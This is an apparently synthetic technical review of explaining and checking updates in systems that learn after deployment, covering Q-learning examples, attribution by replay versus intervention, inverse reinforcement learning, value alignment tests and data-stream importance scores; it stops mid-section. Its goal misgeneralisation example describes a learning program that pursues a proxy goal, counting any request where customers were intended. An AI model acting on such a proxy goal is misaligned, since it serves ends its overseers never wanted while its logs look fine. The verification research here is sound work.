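# Explaining how autonomous systems learn after deployment, and checking that the learning serves its intended goals

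## What learning after deployment is, and what an explanation of it must show

In learning after deployment, technically called online learning, a computer system changes its behaviour while people are using it, based on data from that use. Some robots, health apps, coding assistants and programs that adjust their own settings learn this way. The system that is running is then slightly different from the one that was tested before release, so somebody has to find out what it has learned since, which experience led to that learning, and whether its designers would approve.

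Most AI systems avoid the problem by not learning after deployment. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that current models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. When the world no longer matches the training data, human experts collect new data and build a new model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this habit "train-then-fix" and argue against it for systems that cannot find a perfect rule of behaviour but still receive a usable score for their results. They think a ride-hailing platform should keep learning, for example, whereas a checkers program that has solved the game can stop. They point to Lyft, whose 2021 system for matching drivers with riders was the first documented system in ride-hailing to revise its own behaviour from live results.

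The obvious objection to learning after deployment is safety, since engineers can test a fixed system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply, correctly, that a fixed system degrades as the world changes. But a system that changes after its tests still needs some other kind of check, and explanations of what it has learned might provide one.

### From one result to a changed system

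A system that learns after deployment repeatedly acts, observes the result, and changes something it has stored. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes a web application that has to respond within 500 milliseconds. A developer guesses that switching off the search function will be enough when more than 1,000 people are on the site, but the guess may be wrong. A learning version of the application measures the response time, finds that the rule doesn't work, and tries other combinations of features at random. In the paper's illustration the sixth try works, but real visitors experience the five failed tries before it.

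There the system revises a rule. Other systems revise the numerical weights of a neural network, a table of estimates, or plain text, such as a note an assistant stores after one task and retrieves before the next. An update is any one of these changes.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from the consequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent (the system that learns) interacts with an environment. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the reward is a number that measures how good the action was. The aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Two other quantities matter for explanations. The action value is the total reward to expect, now and later, from taking a particular action in a particular situation. The advantage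 is how much that value exceeds the average value of the actions the policy might take in that situation.

Somebody has to define the rewards, because the environment does not supply them, and the definition has large effects. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the objective is arrival time or fuel consumption. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) treats the reward as a likely place for human error, because it has to balance goals that often conflict. Splitting it into one reward per goal makes the balance easier to see.

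### Continuous updating, retraining and drift

"Learning from users" can mean two different things. With continuous updating, the running system changes itself after each result or small batch of results. With frequent retraining, the running copy stays fixed while its maker collects user data, trains a new version elsewhere and swaps it in. The interval between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can be short. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports an interval of five hours in *real time rl for composer*.

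Retraining and continuous updating are hard to explain for different reasons. A retrained checkpoint combines the effects of a great many interactions, so comparing it with the previous checkpoint is straightforward, but tracing the difference to any single interaction is hard. With continuous updating, each change has an identifiable trigger, but that trigger may no longer be available. *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) notes that algorithms of this kind generally discard each observation as soon as they have used it. Unless somebody keeps a log and some old copies of the model, there is nothing left to compare or trace.

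The boundary between the two is not sharp. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is also a way of learning, and say the difference is whether a human-run pipeline or the system itself decides when to do it. Theorists also use "online learning" more narrowly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) uses the term for a setting in which a program makes a prediction, receives the true answer and updates, and its predictions do not affect the data that come next. Lyft's system does not meet that last condition, because every match moves a driver to another part of the city.

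Designers accept all this mainly because of drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation it is trying to learn. Muschalik and colleagues define drift as a difference in the joint probability of inputs and outcomes, $P_t(x, y)$, between two moments. That probability factors into $P_t(x)$, how common each input is, and $P_t(y \mid x)$, how outcomes depend on inputs. If a shop's website gets more visitors at night, only $P_t(x)$ has changed. If its pages become more demanding, so that the same number of visitors needs more computing power, $P_t(y \mid x)$ has changed, and the old model will probably start making mistakes.

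Behdin and colleagues trace change after deployment to four sources: the system's own actions, outside conditions, new goals, and situations that never came up in training. New goals are the hard case for anyone checking an update, because designers whose priorities shift may reject an update they once wanted, even if the learning was not at fault.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a program manages the servers of that shop. The site is busy, and the program's action values for this situation are 3.0 for "add a server" and 3.5 for "do nothing". It normally takes the action with the higher value, which here is to do nothing. Occasionally it tries the other action to gather information, and today it adds a server. Response times fall, and the reward is high.

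Q-learning, a standard method, converts this experience into an update with a rule that *Learning to Factor Policies and Action-Value Functions* (2017) sets out. In simpler notation it reads

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, (T - Q_{\text{old}}), \qquad T = r + \gamma B$$

Here $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the action's estimated value before and after the update. The target $T$ is the new evidence about that value. It equals the reward $r$ just received plus $\gamma B$, where $B$ is the value of the best action in the next situation and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap between $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $T$ that one update closes.

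Let the reward be 4.4, the discount 0.9 and the best action value in the next situation 4.0. The target is then 4.4 + 3.6 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of adding a server becomes

$$3.0 + 0.2 \times (8 - 3.0) = 4.0$$

"Do nothing" still stands at 3.5. The next time the site is this busy, the program adds a server.

The advantages also change sign. For a policy that picks the two actions equally often, the average value rises from 3.25 to 3.75. The advantage of adding a server goes from −0.25 to +0.25, and that of doing nothing falls from +0.25 to −0.25, even though the update did not change the value of doing nothing.

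An update explanation is an account of such a change. A complete one answers four questions:

1. What changed?
2. Which experience caused it?
3. How will behaviour differ?
4. Did the designers want that?

In the example, one number changed from 3.0 to 4.0, which is easy to see in a small table. In a neural network, a single update can change a vast number of weights at once, and a person looking at them would learn almost nothing about the program's choices. Changed numbers can also mislead. Muschalik and colleagues distinguish a change in a model's form from a change in the function it computes. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, can take on a completely new structure and still give the same answers.

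The change had more than one cause. Today's trial produced the target of 8, but 3.6 of that came from an estimate of the next situation, which earlier experiences had built up. And the trial flipped the choice only because the old value was as high as 3.0. Had it been 2.0, the same target would have raised it to 3.2, and the program would have gone on doing nothing. Attribution, which assigns each past experience its share in a change, has to divide the credit among these causes, and there is more than one defensible way to do it.

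As for behaviour, the program now makes a different choice on a busy site. A target of 5 would have lifted the value only to 3.4, and nobody watching would have noticed anything. A neural network also generalises across similar situations, so the same experience could alter the choice on a half-busy site that the trial never involved. One way to put a size on the difference is what Muschalik and colleagues call the expected discrepancy, the average distance between the outputs of the old and new models over the inputs that the system is likely to meet:

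$$\Delta(h_r, h_t) = \int \lVert h_t(x) - h_r(x) \rVert \, p(x)\, dx$$

where $h_r$ is the earlier model used for reference and $h_t$ the current one. A single average does not locate the change, though. A large difference on rare inputs and a small one on common inputs can give the same figure.

The numbers don't show whether the designers wanted the change. The busy spell may have been a rush of customers, or it may have been another company's program copying the catalogue, in which case the shop will now pay for an extra server whenever that program comes back. If the reward counts response time and leaves out cost, the 4.4 was accurate but didn't measure everything the designers cared about.

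### Why explaining single decisions is not enough

Explanation methods mostly explain one decision or the current model. For the server program, they give two true statements: yesterday the program did nothing because 3.5 is more than 3.0, and today it adds a server because 4.0 is more than 3.5. A reader with both statements can work out that a value rose in this situation, but not which trial raised it, what else the update affected, or whether the change is good for the shop's owner. A reader with only today's statement can't tell that there was an update.

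Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* that explanation methods usually assume a static system, and they call explaining changing systems an open question. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) argue in *Delta-Audit* that inspecting a single model can show what it relies on now but doesn't explain the update. They propose scoring how much each input matters to the old and new versions, then subtracting one set of scores from the other. They tested this comparison on pairs of small models that they had trained offline with different settings, so the results don't yet show whether it can explain learning in use.

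*ReasonX* (2026) illustrates with a small simulation how an explanation can become outdated. It imitates retraining by splitting a set of income records into two halves and fitting a small decision tree to each. For the same person, some of the rules about what would have to differ to change the prediction held for the first tree but not fully for the second. Anyone who had planned around the old rules would have been misled. Both trees were trained offline, and the comparison does not identify which records caused the rules to change.

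### Three readers, and three things to check against

The shop's owner, the programmer who wrote the reward and an outside auditor would each want something different from an explanation of the server update. The owner, who is the user here, needs to know what the program will do tomorrow and whether she can rely on it. The programmer, as the developer, is looking for faults in the reward or the data. Metzger and colleagues likewise separate users' trust from developers' debugging in their user study.

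An auditor needs a record that goes back further than the latest change. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, which are living documents where designers record what a system is optimising for and track changes to their choices and assumptions. The reports are open to outside monitors and regulators as well as to the designers. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards, the short standard descriptions that developers publish with a model, would not be enough, because the cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, and what evidence would count against those expectations. This seems right, and it matters for updates because almost any update can look reasonable afterwards if nobody wrote down beforehand what the program was supposed to learn.

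The readers also differ in how much they can absorb. Muschalik and colleagues warn that frequent explanations can overwhelm a user, and that noisy data produce changes that soon reverse. They would therefore let users set the sensitivity. An auditor, however, may well want a record of every update, including the ones that reversed.

All of them need something to check the update against. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguishes between a system's ideal specification (what its designers want), design specification (the blueprint they build from) and revealed specification (how the system behaves). For a learning system, these correspond closely to the intended goal, the written reward and the observed behaviour.

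Checking against the written reward means testing whether adding a server on busy days earns more reward, on average, than doing nothing. One trial is not enough to show this, since the 8 may have been luck. Checking against observed behaviour tests the explanation as well as the program. If the explanation predicts extra servers at busy times, the logs should show them. Even if they do, that is weak evidence of why the program added them. Metzger and colleagues consider it impossible to deduce from situations, actions and rewards alone how a learning agent of realistic complexity makes its decisions.

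Checking an update against the intended goal requires information from outside the program, such as the monthly bill or the owner's opinion. An update can satisfy the written reward and still fail this check. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where software sends more patrols to areas with more documented arrests and can thereby amplify racial bias in the arrests. Such a system could appear to improve with every update if it were judged by its own records.

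### What different kinds of evidence can show

Under certain assumptions, theory can show what can be worked out about a system in principle, such as whether anyone could infer its goal from its behaviour alone, but it cannot show that a working system meets those assumptions.

Computer experiments can compare an explanation with a known right answer. The cleanest use a planted change, which is a behaviour or belief that experimenters deliberately train into a model. A planted change may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. In much of the experimental work, the system being explained also learned offline or had already stopped changing, so success there may not carry over to a system that is still learning.

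Testing whether an explanation helps anyone requires studies with people. Metzger and colleagues had 54 software engineers carry out tasks with an explanation tool, and measured their performance as well as how useful and easy to use they found the tool. Keeping performance separate from these ratings is useful because people can like a tool and still draw wrong conclusions from it.

Observing a system in use captures real users and real drift, but there is usually no known right answer to check the system against. Lyft alternated between matching policies on live traffic before the full release, and Behdin and colleagues report that the learning version brings in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. This is good evidence that the learning succeeded by the company's own measure, but it doesn't show what the algorithm learned in a given city in a given week, or which rides it learned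 from.

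## What theory says about tracing an update to its cause and inferring a learned goal

To say which ride, or which trial of an extra server, caused a change, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. With a fixed training set, this means removing the example and retraining on the rest, which is easy to define but takes a lot of computation. A system that learns in use has no fixed training set, because what it learns on Monday affects what it does on Tuesday, and so what it can learn from then. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that "without it" has two meanings for such a system, which can give different answers. The paper has proofs but no experiments, and its main example is small enough to check by hand.

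### Two meanings of "without that lesson"

In the shop example, the trial leads the program to add a server again at the next busy spell, and that result goes into its log too. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much the first trial contributed to the program's state a week later. She can rerun the learner on the week's log exactly as recorded, skipping only the update from that trial. Rege calls this replay. But the log still includes the second busy spell, with its extra server. Without that update, the program would normally have done nothing there, so replay trains it on an experience it probably wouldn't have had.

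The alternative, conditional intervention, keeps the history fixed only up to and including the trial. The engineer cancels the update, then lets the altered program act for itself and collect its own data for the rest of the week. She doesn't erase the trial in either case, so the extra server still ran and the customers got their pages quickly, but the program learned nothing from it.

In symbols, let $h$ be the history up to and including the lesson, $c$ one possible continuation, and $F$ whatever the engineer measures about the learner at the end. The number $\epsilon$ rescales the lesson: 0 leaves it alone and −1 cancels it. If $\theta_\epsilon(h,c)$ is the learner's final state after it has processed $h$ and $c$, the replay effect is

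$$\Delta^{\text{rep}}(h,c) = F(\theta_\epsilon(h,c)) - F(\theta_0(h,c))$$

Intervention needs one more ingredient, $Q_\epsilon(c \mid h)$, the probability of each continuation when the rescaled learner is the one acting:

$$\Delta^{\text{int}}(h) = \sum_c Q_\epsilon(c \mid h)\, F(\theta_\epsilon(h,c)) - \sum_c Q_0(c \mid h)\, F(\theta_0(h,c))$$

Replay concerns the one future that occurred, while intervention averages over possible futures. The fair comparison is therefore with replay averaged over the futures that the unaltered learner might have met. Rege relates the two for small changes in the lesson's weight by differentiating the first sum with the product rule:

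$$I^{\text{int}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[I^{\text{rep}} \mid h\right] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F(\theta_0(h,c))$$

Here each $I$ is the rate at which the corresponding effect changes at $\epsilon = 0$, and $\dot{Q}$ is the rate at which the probability of a continuation changes. The first term on the right is average replay, and the second corrects for a different learner collecting different data.

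The correction is zero when the learner has no influence on its data. For example, replay is correct on average for a program that predicts tomorrow's rainfall, because the rain does not depend on the forecast. The shop's program and Lyft's both influence their data.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is a learning problem named after slot machines. Each arm pays with its own probability, and the learner has to find out by pulling which one is better. Rege uses two arms, 0 and 1, and two rounds. The whole policy is a single number $p$, the probability of pulling arm 1. A pull that pays nothing leaves $p$ unchanged. A pull that pays moves $p$ towards the arm that paid:

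$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p) + \begin{cases} \eta / p & \text{if arm 1 paid} \\ -\eta/(1-p) & \text{if arm 0 paid} \end{cases}$$

The logit of $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5. The step size is $\eta$. Dividing by the probability of the pull gives extra weight to rewards from an arm the learner rarely tries.

Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and each arm gives a reward half the time. In round 1 the learner pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. The logit goes from 0 to 1, so $p$ rises to 0.731. The table shows the possible outcomes of round 2, both with the round 1 update kept and with it cancelled.

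| Round 2 | Chance, with lesson | Chance, lesson cancelled | Final $p$, with lesson | Final $p$, lesson cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.134 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.269 |
| No payment | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.500 |

If arm 1 actually paid again in round 2, replay compares the two final values in the first row, and cancelling the lesson changes $p$ by 0.731 − 0.843 = −0.112. Averaging these differences over all three rows, weighted by the chances in the second column, gives −0.160. Intervention takes the altered learner's chances from the third column. That learner ends at 0.500 on average and the original at 0.714, a change of −0.214.

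The question of how much the first lesson mattered has three defensible answers, and the largest is nearly twice the smallest. The gap of 0.053 between average replay and intervention comes from the second round. Without the lesson, the learner pulls arm 1 half the time instead of 73% of the time, so it has fewer chances of another reward from that arm. Replay misses this effect because it holds the pulls fixed.

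### When replay gets the direction wrong

In that example, replay understates the effect but gets its direction right. Rege proves that replay can also get the direction wrong. In the proof, the learner starts with a 1/4 chance of pulling arm 1. The first step size is (ln 3)/4, just enough for one reward from arm 1 to raise that chance to 1/2. Arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 nearly always does, and the second step size is greater than 1.

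Suppose the second step is 2 and both arms always pay. With the first lesson in place, the learner finishes at 0.982 if it pulls arm 1 in round 2 and at 0.018 if it pulls arm 0. If we cancel the lesson but force the same second pulls, it finishes at 0.999 or 0.023. Both values are higher, so under average replay, cancelling the lesson changes the final $p$ by +0.011, which implies that the payment from arm 1 made arm 1 slightly less likely in the end. Under intervention, the change is −0.233, because the altered learner enters round 2 at 1/4, pulls arm 1 only a quarter of the time, and ends at 0.267 on average instead of 0.5.

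The reversal comes from the division by $p$. A reward from arm 1 moves a learner that pulls the arm with probability 1/4 by 2/0.25 = 8 on the logit scale, but moves one that pulls it with probability 1/2 by only 4. In replay, the altered learner gets the larger update as often as the original got the smaller one, although on its own it would have pulled that arm half as often.

Rege's main text gives a different explanation, in which a learner pulls the worse arm, receives nothing, and therefore shifts towards the better arm. That can't be right for this bandit, because a pull that pays nothing doesn't change the policy, and cancelling it would have no effect by either method. The theorem rests on the proof, where the first pull does pay. The example is also extreme, since with a step of 2 a single pull almost completely determines the policy. It shows that replay doesn't always have the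 right sign, but not how often a real system would produce a reversal.

Smaller steps help. With a step size of 0.05 in the first bandit, average replay gives −0.0243 and intervention −0.0249, so a tenfold cut in the step shrinks the gap almost a hundredfold. Rege proves a general version. Let the lesson fall in round $t$ with step size $\eta_t$, let $N$ rounds follow it, and let $S$ be the sum of their step sizes. If $p$ always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and no step exceeds $c/(1-c)$, then the gap between the two rates of change is at most

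$$\frac{K N S\, \eta_t}{16c^3}$$

where $K$ is a limit on how steeply $F$ can change.

This bound is less useful for a system that runs for a long time, because with equal steps it grows with the square of the number of later rounds. For steps of 0.01, $c = 0.1$, 100 later rounds and $F$ equal to $p$ itself, the bound is 62.5, whereas the same proof shows that the replay influence is at most 0.025. The true gap may still be tiny, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and 100 rounds is not many for a ride-hailing platform.

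### What logs can and cannot settle

Even with the best replay information anyone could have, the engineer can't work out the intervention effect in general, so a more thorough replay would not close the gap. Rege grants her the probability of every possible continuation under the unaltered learner and, for each continuation, the final result at every possible weight of the lesson.

The proof builds a family of two-round environments that look identical in all this information. After round 1 the learner's state $\theta$ is 0 if the lesson counted normally and −1 if the engineer cancelled it. In round 2 the environment produces a 1 or a 0, which becomes the learner's final state. The chance of a 1 is $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. For the unaltered learner $\theta$ is 0, so the chance is one half whatever $\gamma$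 is. Replaying the learner through a recorded 1 always ends at 1, and through a recorded 0 at 0, so replay effects are zero everywhere. But cancelling the lesson in the actual environment changes the chance of a 1 to $\sigma(-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 2 the chance falls by 0.38, when $\gamma$ is −2 it rises by 0.38, and when $\gamma$ is 0 it stays the same. To tell these cases apart, the engineer would need to know how the environment would respond to a different learner, and records of the actual learner don't contain that information.

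Logs are enough, however, if the learner affects the future only through its choice of actions. Situations and rewards may depend on everything in the history, including past actions, but not directly on the learner's internal state. The unknown probabilities of the environment then cancel out of the comparison, leaving

$$Q_\epsilon(c \mid h) = Q_0(c \mid h) \prod_{s>t} \frac{\pi_\epsilon(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_0(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

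where $\pi_\epsilon(a_s \mid x_s)$ is the probability that the altered policy takes the recorded action $a_s$ in the recorded situation $x_s$, and $\pi_0$ is the same for the original policy. The engineer can use the original learner's futures and reweight them.

The bandit meets this condition. Futures in which the learner pulled arm 1 in round 2 get a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.684, and those in which it pulled arm 0 get 0.5/0.269 = 1.859. Averaging the altered learner's final values from the table with these weights gives 0.500, the correct answer for intervention, without running the altered learner.

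To do this, the engineer must also know the update rule and the action probabilities, and be able to compute $F$ from the logged distribution. The original learner must also have had some chance of taking any action the altered one would take. A program that always takes its highest-valued action fails this last condition. If it never leaves a busy site alone, its logs contain no information about what happens when a busy site is left alone. The shop's program meets the condition because it occasionally tries the other action.

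Even then, the logs are enough only if the engineer knows their full probability distribution. One shop produces only one continuation, so to estimate an average she would need many copies of the program, or grounds for treating different days as repetitions of one another. She also has to be sure that the learner's state doesn't affect the environment in ways the log misses. For example, customers might see the program's forecast of waiting times and some of them might leave, while the log records only its server decisions. Rege proves that when situations or rewards depend on the learner's state in an unknown way, the logs no longer determine the answer.

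### Which question an attribution answers

Rege argues that much of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods arises because they are used to answer different questions. Rege classifies the methods by what they remove, how they treat later data, and what they measure at the end.

The thing removed may be an item in a dataset or one particular occurrence of it. The distinction matters in adaptive learning because the same payment from arm 1 moves a learner that chooses that arm with probability 1/4 twice as far on the logit scale as one that chooses it with probability 1/2. Later data may be held fixed, or the altered learner may collect some or all of them again. Whether a lesson counts as influential can also depend on the quantity measured. In the first bandit, cancelling the lesson lowers the final probability of arm 1 by 0.214 but doesn't change expected earnings, since both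 arms pay half the time.

Many practical methods, including the gradient-based influence scores used in reinforcement learning, look only at recent data and a nearby checkpoint. Rege offers a way to judge such shortcuts, in which the data respond to the altered learner for $L$ further rounds and are then drawn as they would have been under the original learner. Setting $L = 0$ gives average replay, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives full intervention. The error from stopping early is the sum of what the later rounds would have added. Each round's addition is bounded by the product of three quantities: how far the cancelled lesson still displaces the learner, how strongly the next data react to that displacement, and how much the differing data change the final result. An engineer could pick the smallest $L$ that keeps the error bound acceptable, but she would need to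 know a good deal about how the environment reacts, and she usually doesn't.

An update explanation such as "This experience caused the change" is incomplete until the explainer specifies what happens to later data in the comparison. If the comparison replays the later data as recorded, the claim is about that recorded history and is not a forecast of what would have happened to the system.

### Behaviour that fits many goals

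Even if the engineer has done all this and established that the trial caused the program to add servers at busy times, she still doesn't know what goal the program is now pursuing. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified its basic difficulty. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

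Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, restate the exact condition. In a world with finitely many states, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of rewards $R$, one per state, if and only if for every action $a$

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state when the system follows $\pi$, with $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the expected long-run value of the next state is at least as high under the policy as under $a$.

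A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because no policy then does worse than another. If a reward makes the observed policy optimal, multiplying it by any positive number gives another reward that does too. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This produces a single answer, but it reflects the analyst's choice of rule rather than a finding about the system.

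Collecting more of the same data does not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains ambiguous when the data are unlimited. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a true reward into observations, and an application as a function $g$ that turns a reward into whatever somebody wants to know. The ambiguity does no harm if

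$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards, meaning that any two rewards the data can't separate also give the same answer in use.

Some ambiguity passes this test. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Along any path, the added terms cancel until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. A shaped reward for the shop's program might add reward when the program reaches a quiet site and subtract it when the program leaves one. This reward would look very different from the original but lead to the same optimal decisions in every environment.

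Other ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function can assign any value to transitions that are impossible in the current environment, because those transitions never affect the outcome. If drift makes one of them possible, two reward functions that used to lead to the same decisions may lead to different ones.

Cleverer analysis of the same behaviour cannot remove the ambiguity either. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an object is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is everything that can be computed from it. For example, two rewards that give identical action values also give identical policies and identical logs. New kinds of evidence can help, and they cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. Their results assume a finite number of fully observable states, and much of inverse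 reinforcement learning also assumes a known relation between the reward and the behaviour. That second assumption is harder to justify for a system that is still learning, because some of its behaviour consists of mistakes it hasn't yet corrected.

### Two goals that part on a new day

The shop's program might have learned either of two goals. Under the first, it gains a point for every customer who gets a page quickly. Under the second, it gains a point for every request answered quickly, whoever sent it. Adding a server subtracts 300 points under both. During a rush, the extra server speeds up pages for 1,000 customers with one request each, so adding it yields a net 700 points under either goal. As long as all requests come from customers, the same action is always best under both goals, so nobody can tell from the logs which one the program learned.

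Then another company's program starts copying the catalogue and sends 5,000 requests at an hour when no customers are on the site. Adding a server is now worth −300 under the first goal and 4,700 under the second.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in earlier situations. Writing the reward correctly doesn't prevent this. Even if the shop's reward had counted only customers, it would have produced the same numbers during every rush, and those numbers fit both goals.

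Unlike a fixed system, one that keeps learning can correct a wrong goal, but whether it does depends on the written reward. If the reward counts customers, the first visit from the copying program earns −300 and the system begins to correct itself. If the reward counts requests, the same visit earns 4,700 and further learning strengthens the wrong goal. In both cases, "it adds a server when the site is busy" accurately described the earlier update, but "it has learned to look after customers" was a guess, because nothing in the log could support it over the rival explanation. When an explanation of an update names a goal, it should also name the alternatives that have been ruled out and the situations that ruled them out.

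### What a short test can certify

An owner may not need to know the program's goal, provided it leads to behaviour she would approve of. Brown and colleagues take up this easier question and look for a "driver's test", a small set of questions that separates acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. They call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned if, in every state,

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon$$

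Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$, measured by the human's reward $R$, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the total that the agent's policy $\pi'$ obtains from $s$, also measured by $R$. Exact alignment means $\epsilon = 0$.

The test has to establish that *every* policy that is optimal under the agent's reward is also optimal under the human's. Showing that the agent's reward makes the right policy optimal is not enough, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, and an agent with that reward might do anything.

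Brown and colleagues do this with inequalities. They mainly assume that the agent is rational, meaning it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward of its own, and that its reward and the tester's are both weighted sums of the same known features. For each state, the tester pairs actions that are right by her own standards with wrong ones, and computes how the features expected afterwards differ within each pair. The agent passes if, in every state, each right action scores strictly higher than each wrong one under the agent's own weights.

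Suppose the shop's owner cares about fast pages, with a weight of 2, and server-hours, with a weight of −1. At busy times an extra server brings 4 more fast pages for 4 server-hours, so by her weights it is worth 8 − 4 = 4 more than doing nothing. At quiet times it brings 1 more fast page for the same 4 server-hours, and doing nothing is better by 2. A program with weights $w_1$ for fast pages and $w_2$ for server-hours passes if

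$$4w_1 + 4w_2 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 - 4w_2 > 0$$

If $w_2$ is −1, $w_1$ must be between 1 and 4. A program with $w_1 = 3$ passes, even though its weights differ from the owner's. One with $w_1 = 5$ fails because it would buy servers for a quiet site. Setting both weights to zero also fails, because zero is not greater than zero.

Passing the test is strong evidence when the assumptions hold. The test covers every state of the environment, including those the agent has not yet visited, and requires reading the weights only once. If the agent can only report its reward state by state, the test needs no more questions than there are features. If the agent can only say which of two courses of events it prefers, the number of questions is still modest. For example, two such questions are provably enough in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without entering water. Failing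 the test is weaker evidence, since an agent can behave acceptably without meeting the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

### Where the certificate runs out

Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only watch an agent's actions, and the agent's policy may involve chance, no finite number of observations can verify that the agent is exactly aligned. For example, an agent that makes the right choice 99% of the time in some state has a 0.37 probability of choosing correctly 100 times in a row. The tester can reduce the chance of error by observing more actions, but she can't bring it to zero, and this applies separately to each state she cares about.

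The experiments fit the theory. On random grid worlds, tests that used the agent's weights or queried its preferences were perfectly accurate. Among tests that only queried actions, the most accurate used states along a few especially informative routes and was nearly perfect. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human" whose reward was hidden from the test, the best tests classified every agent correctly, one of them with six questions. A pilot with preferences from real people reached 72% accuracy. All the agents had fixed goals during the tests, so these results are not evidence about systems that learn during or after testing.

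The pilot figure shows how much depends on the shared features, which Brown and colleagues describe as their biggest assumption. They reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that robots can sometimes detect a missing feature and ask about it, and that an approximate match may still make a useful test. These points are true, but the copying program passes because a feature is missing. If the owner's list contains "fast pages" but does not separate pages for customers from pages for anyone, both of the goals above get the same weights and both pass.

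New environments are a further difficulty, because the inequalities depend on what actions lead to. Brown and colleagues partly address this by showing that two specially constructed test environments are enough to check approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and human reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment she likes and see the agent's complete optimal policy in both tests. Because the states must also be the same throughout, the result doesn't cover kinds of situations that nobody thought to represent.

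If a system keeps learning, the certificate covers only the version that was tested. Moving $w_1$ from 3 to 3.5 changes no decision, but the smaller move from 3.9 to 4.1 makes the program start buying servers for a quiet site. If the weights are readable, the owner can recheck the inequalities after every update with very little computation, and how close each inequality is to failing is a better warning than the size of the update. Brown and colleagues give a similar margin for rewards in general, in which a rational agent is $\epsilon$-value aligned if its reward differs from the human's by no more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in any state. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 1, the limit is 0.05. Some robots can show a teacher the reward they have learned, but a large neural network may have no such list of reward weights to read.

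The strict assumption of rationality also fails while a system is learning. The trial that began the shop's update was an action the program rated below doing nothing, and any system that explores takes such actions on purpose. A tester who saw the trial would draw the wrong conclusion about the program's goal.

Drift can invalidate the certificate even if the program never changes. A program with weights of 1.5 and −1 passes the owner's test. If the shop's pages then become heavier, so that an extra server at busy times brings only 2.5 more fast pages instead of 4, the owner still wants the server, because it is worth 2.5 × 2 − 4 = 1 to the owner. Under the program's weights it is now worth 2.5 × 1.5 − 4 = −0.25, so the program stops adding it. A log of updates would not record this, because the program did not change. To catch it, the owner has to recompute the test whenever the environment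 or the program changes.

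## Experiments on data streams: reporting which inputs a changing model relies on

A check that has to be repeated after every update must require little computation. Scores for how much a changing model relies on each of its inputs are among the explanations that require the least. Researchers have tested these scores on data streams, in which records arrive one at a time and the model learns from each before the next arrives. Most of these models make forecasts that don't affect the next record, so the problem of a different learner collecting different data doesn't arise.

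### Scrambling one input

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when somebody scrambles one input. An engineer takes a set of records, shuffles the values of that input among them, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much worse the predictions get. For a model $h$ and input $j$,

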